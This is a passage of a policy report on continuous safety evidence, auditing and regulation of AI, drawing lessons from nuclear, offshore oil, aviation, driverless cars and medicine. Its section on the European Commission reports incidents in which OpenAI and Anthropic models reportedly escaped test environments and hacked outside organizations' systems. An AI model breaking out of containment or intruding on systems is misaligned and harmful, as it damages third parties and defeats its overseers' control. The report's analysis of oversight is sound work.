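A cycle can start on a schedule or after an event such as a model update, drift or unusual performance. For the invented scan reader, a legal duty of accuracy would be translated into the risk of overlooking an urgent finding, which would be measured as a miss rate with a limit of 1 in 1,000. The specialists' 100 daily checks would supply the evidence. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) gives two worked examples, one on a customer-support assistant that might leak personal data and the other on drift in a system that forecasts demand.

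In self-assessment, the developer reviews the results and records the status itself. In third-party assessment, an outside auditor sees the reports and evidence, possibly through a direct software connection, and determines the status. A certification body can use evidence from either route to issue certificates that reflect current data.

An outside auditor does not remove the main weakness, because the developer still carries out the first two steps. Suppose the developer translates "accuracy" as the share of scans that the tool sorts correctly. If 2% of scans are urgent, a tool that never flags a scan as urgent scores 98%. The dashboard would stay green, and an auditor who checked only the measurements would find nothing wrong. A regulator should approve the translation from rule to metric before looking at any results, and require a new approval whenever the developer changes it.

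### Continuous and periodic review

Continuous monitoring has a large advantage over yearly audits when a known kind of failure becomes more common. If the scan reader's miss rate rises from 0.001 to 0.005 at a random time of year, the next yearly audit would come six months later on average, after about 1,460 extra missed findings. The best of the monitors described earlier would detect the rise in about 12 days, after about 100 extra missed findings.

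But a monitor measures only what somebody decided to measure. It would not have revealed the problem with Epic's definition of sepsis, for instance. Srivastava therefore separates continuous assurance into four activities, none of which requires constantly rerunning every test. For the scan reader, they could divide the work like this:

| Activity | What happens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
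| Continuous monitoring | Specialists check 100 scans a day | Harms that nobody measures |
| Calendar review | A yearly look at definitions, limits and open defeaters | Failures that begin the day after |
| Scheduled challenge | Outsiders try to make the tool or its alarms fail | Weaknesses the outsiders do not think of |
| Event-triggered reassessment | New tests after retraining or a serious incident | Slow changes that set off no trigger |

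Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar mix of periodic reviews and automated monitoring for the most capable models. The reviews would cover things that change slowly, such as safety culture, and the monitoring would cover things that can change overnight. They also want audit findings to expire automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

The developer should investigate each alarm first, then send it to the regulator together with its response. If a regulator supervised 500 tools and watched every monitor itself, it would receive almost ten false alarms a week even if each monitor raised only one a year. Leaving the first investigation to the developer lets the regulator concentrate on alarms that the developer handled badly and on tools whose monitors never go off.

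### Levels of assurance and the American proposals

Two audits can reach the same conclusion even if one had far more access to the evidence. In a January 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on secure access to confidential information. Auditors would look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI.

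The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly assess a particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company's risks.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 would take progressively less on trust. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organizationally feasible yet.

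Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Even a favourable AAL-2 audit would not rule out that the company had deceived the auditors, and a regulator that relies on one should say so.

Companies often choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Suppose a flawed dossier has a 30% chance of getting past any one auditor. A developer that can try three and report only the best result has a 66% chance of getting it past at least one. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts that prevent this kind of shopping, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. One option would be for developers to pay a fixed fee to the regulator, which then assigns the auditor.

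Auditors also need supervision. The proposal calls for a non-profit modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that inspects the auditors of listed companies. The non-profit would set standards for AI auditors, subject to government approval, and could revoke their accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that assess AI companies and could gain from more auditing, so their recommendations deserve scrutiny, though they have also proposed strict rules for their own profession.

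A bill before the US Congress would give government more of the work. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. The bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, or about $91 million a year for a single continuing violation.

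A public board would not depend on fees from the companies it assesses, but it could still adopt their views, especially if its experts come from those companies and hope to return. It would also compete with them for the few specialists available. The most practical arrangement may be for accredited auditors to do most of the detailed work, while a public authority sets the limits, repeats a random share of the audits and makes the final decision. Publishing its reasons would make undue leniency easier to notice.

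### What the European Commission has done since August 2026

The European Commission's new powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, and its AI Office used them within weeks to send the first formal requests for information.

Accounts differ on when the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, the weekend when Commissioner Henna Virkkunen posted about compliance with the Act. According to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), the Commission confirmed on 1 September that requests had gone to more than 30 companies.

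According to Mondaq, the 30-odd companies were those that had not published summaries of their training data, and the questions to them concerned copyright, so that number is little evidence about safety. A separate set of requests dealt with security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, which make up much of what a dossier should contain. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. If the answers to those requests are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

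The Commission is also trying to build its own expertise. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is setting up secure environments to test the most advanced models, so that it does not have to rely on what providers tell it. Mätzler adds that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. A panel of independent scientists also supports the Office.

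The Commission faced its first serious test after incidents in the summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during security tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) attributes Anthropic's incidents to a testing partner's mistake that left the models connected to the real internet. The Commission sent each company two requests for information and received their replies on 24 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their risk assessments since.

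On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Some earlier reports had called these requests an investigation, but as of 5 December the Commission had not announced one or fined either company.

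A formal case would also have to settle whether the AI Act covers models that are still in testing. Some lawyers say it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could act only after containment had failed. But according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That would give the Commission grounds to ask for a developer's safety evidence before a model escapes.

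## What safety records have achieved in nuclear power, aviation, oil and medicine

Regulators who ask AI developers for living safety evidence are borrowing from industries that have kept such evidence for decades. Some of those industries are now very safe, but it is hard to tell how much the records contributed, because new rules usually came with better equipment, more money and a strong desire to avoid repeating a recent disaster.

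### Nuclear power

The closest precedent for a living dossier is the living probabilistic safety assessment, or living PSA, a mathematical model of how a nuclear plant could have an accident and how often to expect one. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency (2019), many plants update theirs when the design or operation changes, when engineers learn more about how the plant behaves in a fault, or when better data or methods appear. The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, advises in *Living probabilistic safety assessment (LPSA)* (1999) that engineers be able to trace each part of the model to plant data or, where data are lacking, to a recorded assumption.

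The model starts with events that could lead to an accident, such as losing outside electricity, and follows each one through the safety systems that would have to fail before the reactor core overheats. For each sequence,

core damage frequency = frequency of the event × probability that the safety systems then fail

and the plant's total is the sum over all sequences. Suppose an invented plant loses outside power once in 20 years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start 1 time in 50. If these failures were independent, both generators would fail 1 time in 2,500. But a single cause, such as contaminated fuel, can stop both, and the engineers put the probability of that at 1 in 1,000. The frequency is then

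0.05 × (0.02² + 0.001) = 0.00007 per year

or about once in 14,000 years. Most of it comes from the shared cause.

Engineers update the model with data from the plant. Suppose the original estimate of 1 in 50 is weighted as 100 earlier starts with 2 failures. If the generators then fail 3 of their next 50 test starts, the new estimate is 5 in 150, or 1 in 30, and the frequency rises to about once in 9,500 years. Under a limit of once in 10,000 years, this sequence alone would put the plant in breach, even though it has never had an accident.

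A risk monitor is software that recalculates the risk as equipment goes in and out of service. Both operators and regulators use them, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *CSNI Technical Opinion Papers*. In the invented example, the sequence is 15 times as likely as usual while one of the generators is under repair, so a three-day repair carries about an eighth of a normal year's risk. The operator might accept that risk but decide not to take a cooling pump apart in the same week.

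This has probably prevented some dangerous combinations of repairs, but nobody can count the accidents it averted. By 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years, and at least five cores had melted (one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and three at Fukushima). That is about one per 3,000 reactor-years, over three times the limit of one per 10,000. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl are weak evidence against living PSAs, which were not yet common at the time.

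Fukushima is more troubling. The tsunami flooded backup generators and electrical equipment at several reactors at once, the kind of shared cause that dominates the invented example. A model includes such a cause only if somebody thinks of it and takes it seriously. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japanese nuclear governance before the accident encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formal requirements were still met. Many countries have since extended their models to cover sites with several reactors and combinations of natural hazards.

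AI would be hard to fit into such a model. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), commissioned by the British nuclear regulator, warns that AI systems generally lack a specification of how they should behave and that nobody can see how they reach their decisions. Both problems make it very difficult to list what could go wrong, and testing can only partly compensate. An engineer can write "fails to start, 1 in 50" for a generator, but may not know what the relevant failures are for a neural network that interprets inspection images.

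For nuclear plants, Adelard recommends assessing the whole system around the AI component, including the people and any separate monitor that limits what the AI can do, and accepting AI where that system can tolerate its mistakes. Many proposed uses are in design and maintenance, where people may find it easier to check the output. The report largely sets aside systems that keep learning in operation, which Adelard considers mostly infeasible to assure.

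### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha killed 167 of the 229 people on board. The public inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that operators should submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date*). Britain adopted the rule in 1992. From 30 November 1995, nobody could lawfully operate an installation without a case that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had accepted. Operators originally had to resubmit their cases every three years, so the cases were, at least formally, living documents.

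HSE accepted 225 safety cases for existing installations by the deadline and refused none. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, many passed only after the operator committed to major improvements. The lack of refusals could reflect leniency or successful negotiation. By March 1995, HSE had sent operators 13 notes about problems they had to resolve before acceptance and 575 about problems that might prevent it.

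The most quoted evidence of success is an estimated 70% fall in risk, from HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). HSE took 13 installations whose safety cases contained enough numbers and added up the expected deaths before and after the planned improvements. The total fell from 4 a year to 1.19. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the figures came from the operators' own models, some of the improvements had not yet been made, and three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. HSE also warned that the regulations were probably only one of several causes, but the Oil & Gas Journal later reported the figure as a reduction achieved "through the safety case regime".

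The survey evidence in the same evaluation is similarly mixed. Of 21 companies, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while ten of the other twelve named the inquiry's report as the main influence. Among 1,102 offshore workers, 72% felt more confident that somebody was managing the risks, but almost a quarter thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE. This suggests that the document had not reached all the workers it covered.

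Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made*, studied leaks of oil and gas, which can cause explosions like the one on Piper Alpha. They found that leaks fell by 3.2% a year from 1995 to 2011, after allowing for each installation's age, type, location and water depth. The worst leaks fell faster, from about 19 a year in the late 1990s to fewer than 4. They take this as a sign that the regime works.

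Their tables give reasons for doubt. The data begin after the regulations took effect, so there is no earlier period for comparison. Once the model includes the price of oil, which affects how much companies produce and spend on upkeep, the downward trend is no longer statistically significant. When the model estimates each year separately, leaks barely change until 2004, then are 26% to 42% below the 1995 level from 2006 to 2010. A rule from 1992 does not easily explain a fall that began more than a decade later, although Britain did revise the regulations in 2005. The same estimates put 2011 at nearly five times the 1995 level, which looks like a fault in the data.

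Leaks have not stopped. Offshore Technology reports 73 in 2016, after which HSE wrote to the operators. The safety case regime probably made companies examine their installations and fix some serious problems, especially on the oldest platforms, though probably nobody can say how large the effect was.

### The Nimrod and paper safety

In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts that Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case contained many errors and missed the most important dangers.

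Haddon-Cave's 2009 review explains how this could happen. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a way to document this. When the contractor handed the work over, about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified. In a dossier, these would be defeaters, and the safety claim was accepted with most of them unanswered. *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the Nimrod to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time arguing that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

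The Nimrod is only one example, and nobody knows how many safety cases have exposed a fault in time. But it shows that a bad safety case can be worse than having none, because the lack of one might have worried somebody.

### Civil aviation and DO-178

Software on airliners has a much better record. Developers follow DO-178C, the current version of a standard from the early 1980s. They must link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Kierans and colleagues argue that this documentation lets authorities audit the software and has helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability.

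Engineers often point out that fatal airliner crashes caused by software that failed to meet its written requirements are extremely rare. The documentation probably helps, since a missing test is easy to spot when every requirement needs one. It is impossible to say how much it helps, because all airliner software goes through a similar process, leaving no comparison group, and because backup computers, trained pilots and independent crash investigators also make flying safer.

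The standard also leaves a gap, because software can meet its requirements even when those requirements are wrong. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Their flight-control software had worked as designed, repeatedly pushing the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Other aviation standards are supposed to catch wrong requirements, but they did not in this case. The gap is wider for most AI systems, because nobody can write their full requirements.

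### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the closest thing to a test of living evidence for AI, because developers argue for safety before release and then count crashes. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, also combines the two steps. It requires manufacturers to show the approval authority how they manage safety and to report critical incidents after sale. UN negotiators have also drafted broader rules for automated driving that add an explicit safety case.

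The American company Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are ready, and publishes crash data as a check afterwards. Its latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas, up to June 2026. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published an independent study in July 2026 covering about 50 million earlier miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives its main rates:

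| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Who calculated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | Waymo |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | Waymo |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | Waymo |
| Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | IIHS |

The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. With so few crashes, the true reduction could by chance be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the human figure is exact. The figure for all injuries is based on about 180 crashes, so it is much less affected by chance. It includes a correction for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

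Deaths are too rare to judge separately. American drivers cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to cause only about three over the total distance Waymo has driven. The comparison also leaves out motorways. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) add that the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers, so part of the gap may come from automatic emergency braking, which a new car with a human driver could also have.

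The independent study found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure, which makes the results hard to dismiss as marketing. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that results varied by city, and that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though on a small sample. Waymo's newer data for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes. The two Austin figures are compatible because they count different crashes over different periods.

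The researchers could do this only because Waymo voluntarily reports its mileage. Other companies must report crashes to the federal government but not the distance driven, so their crash rates can't be calculated from these reports. According to Infobae, the institute's president, David Harkey, considers current data collection inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns in the same article that dashboards of totals can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures.

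The totals also pool many versions of the software. To show at 95% confidence that a new version causes fewer serious crashes than human drivers do, Waymo would need to drive it about 14 million miles without a serious crash. That would take nearly four weeks at its recent rate of 50 million miles in three months. Few developers have a fleet large enough to do this for each release. The data are good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on these streets, but they cannot show whether the safety case helped make them safer.

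### Medicines and medical devices

Makers of drugs and devices send regulators periodic safety reports, but in two of the best-known failures the decisive evidence came from other sources. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in September 2004, more than five years after it was approved in the United States, when a clinical trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. DePuy recalled its ASR metal hip in August 2010, about seven years after it first went on sale, after the joint registry for England and Wales showed that about 1 in 8 patients with the implant needed another operation within five years.

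Periodic reports are poorly suited to such problems because they rely heavily on complaints. Heart attacks are common among older patients, so a doctor has little reason to blame the painkiller for one. A trial reveals the harm by comparing patients who take the drug with patients who do not, and a registry does so by tracking everyone with an implant, whether or not anybody complains. A periodic report can still collect these findings and force the manufacturer to respond to them. It is difficult to establish how often the report itself gives the first warning, since it repeats signals that doctors, trials and registries have already found. For the invented scan reader, the specialists' random checks serve the same purpose as the registry.

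### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) argues, as Greenblatt later did about AI companies, that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't, a tendency called confirmation bias. The regulator may then adopt the developer's way of thinking instead of challenging it. Leveson recommends that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

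In a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft do not suffer from the same bias. Another message on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, describes companies that present the same case for the same equipment to aviation authorities and to safety-case regulators, and reports no systematic bias among the assessors. This is one expert's impression, and an assessor's bias is hard for a colleague to see. The comparison is still fair, because an engineer who fills in a compliance checklist also wants the product to pass, and the 737 MAX was approved despite its design flaws.

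Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, support safety cases but accept part of the criticism. They reject some objections as false, such as the claim that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but consider confirmation bias a credible risk. They also call the evidence that safety cases are worth the effort "poor". The main study of the question relied on published literature and interviews, and success stories from large projects are little more than detailed anecdotes.

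Better evidence will be hard to get. No company will pay to do its safety work twice, once with a safety case and once without, and few companies publish their cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that good evidence is also hard to get for most other safety activities. They therefore propose comparing safety cases with alternatives, such as detailed compulsory standards, and studying how each one changes what engineers do. They also suggest that safety cases may work partly because writing one by hand forces engineers to understand their system. If so, a developer that automates its dossier could produce a tidier document but lose that benefit.

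One proposed remedy for bias is a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues recommended that regulators review one alongside each AI safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. That history justifies caution, but it is a weak reason to reject risk cases for AI, because the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case found serious gaps by writing counter-cases, which are much the same thing.

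### What the records cost

The best cost figures come from the North Sea. HSE estimated that the regulations had cost the industry between £1.19 billion and £1.36 billion by the end of 1995, or £5 million to £6 million for each of 225 installations. The total includes repairs and new equipment as well as paperwork, so much of the money was spent directly on safety. HSE's economists forecast benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion over 15 years, but at the time the companies could put a figure on only a small part of the benefits.

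Smaller companies had particular trouble with the bureaucracy. Three of them were too busy to take part in the survey, so the extent of the trouble is uncertain and the results probably look better than they should. One company complained that it had to write separate cases for installations of identical design. An AI regulator could avoid this duplication by letting a developer submit one core argument for a product and a short supplement for each hospital.

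Gathering evidence is also a greater burden for small developers. If a specialist needs five minutes to check a scan, the invented hospital's 100 daily checks take more than eight hours, which is a full-time job. A start-up with one customer needs the same 2,995 checks to support a limit of 1 in 1,000 as a company with 200 customers. Small developers would benefit most from shared archives of checked scans, as long as the scans stay out of the training data.

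Good records may also save some money. Kierans and colleagues cite interviews in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that a nuclear operator that thoroughly documents how it manages risk can reduce its liability and get insurance more easily. These are opinions about what would happen, and insurers know far less about AI than about reactors.

### What AI lacks

All these industries built their records around designs that change slowly. A backup generator tested last year is much the same machine today. Solaiman (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, notes that medical device rules have typically assumed locked algorithms, not ones that keep learning. Even a locked model may be replaced within months, so its record has little time to grow.

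Engineers in older industries also know how their products fail. Metal cracks, pumps leak and fuel burns, so a safety case can explain which design decision prevents each failure. Feakins and colleagues observe that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the argument. They criticize frontier AI developers for relying too much on tests that found nothing wrong. The criticism is reasonable, but it is hard to act on while nobody knows which training decisions reliably prevent which failures.

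Third, AI lacks a long operating history, though people can trust such a history too much, as they did with the Nimrod. Some AI products can build one up quickly. The scan reader would read 730,000 scans in its first year, and specialists would check 36,500 of them, far more trials than a backup generator gets in its lifetime.

However, those trials all involve the same AI model. Every hospital that uses version 2.3 has the same weaknesses, whereas two generators at different plants rarely fail at the same time. A living PSA would have to treat these weaknesses as a shared cause of failure and count them separately from ordinary failures. A developer can limit the damage by releasing each new version to a few hospitals first and leaving the others on the old one until the results are known.
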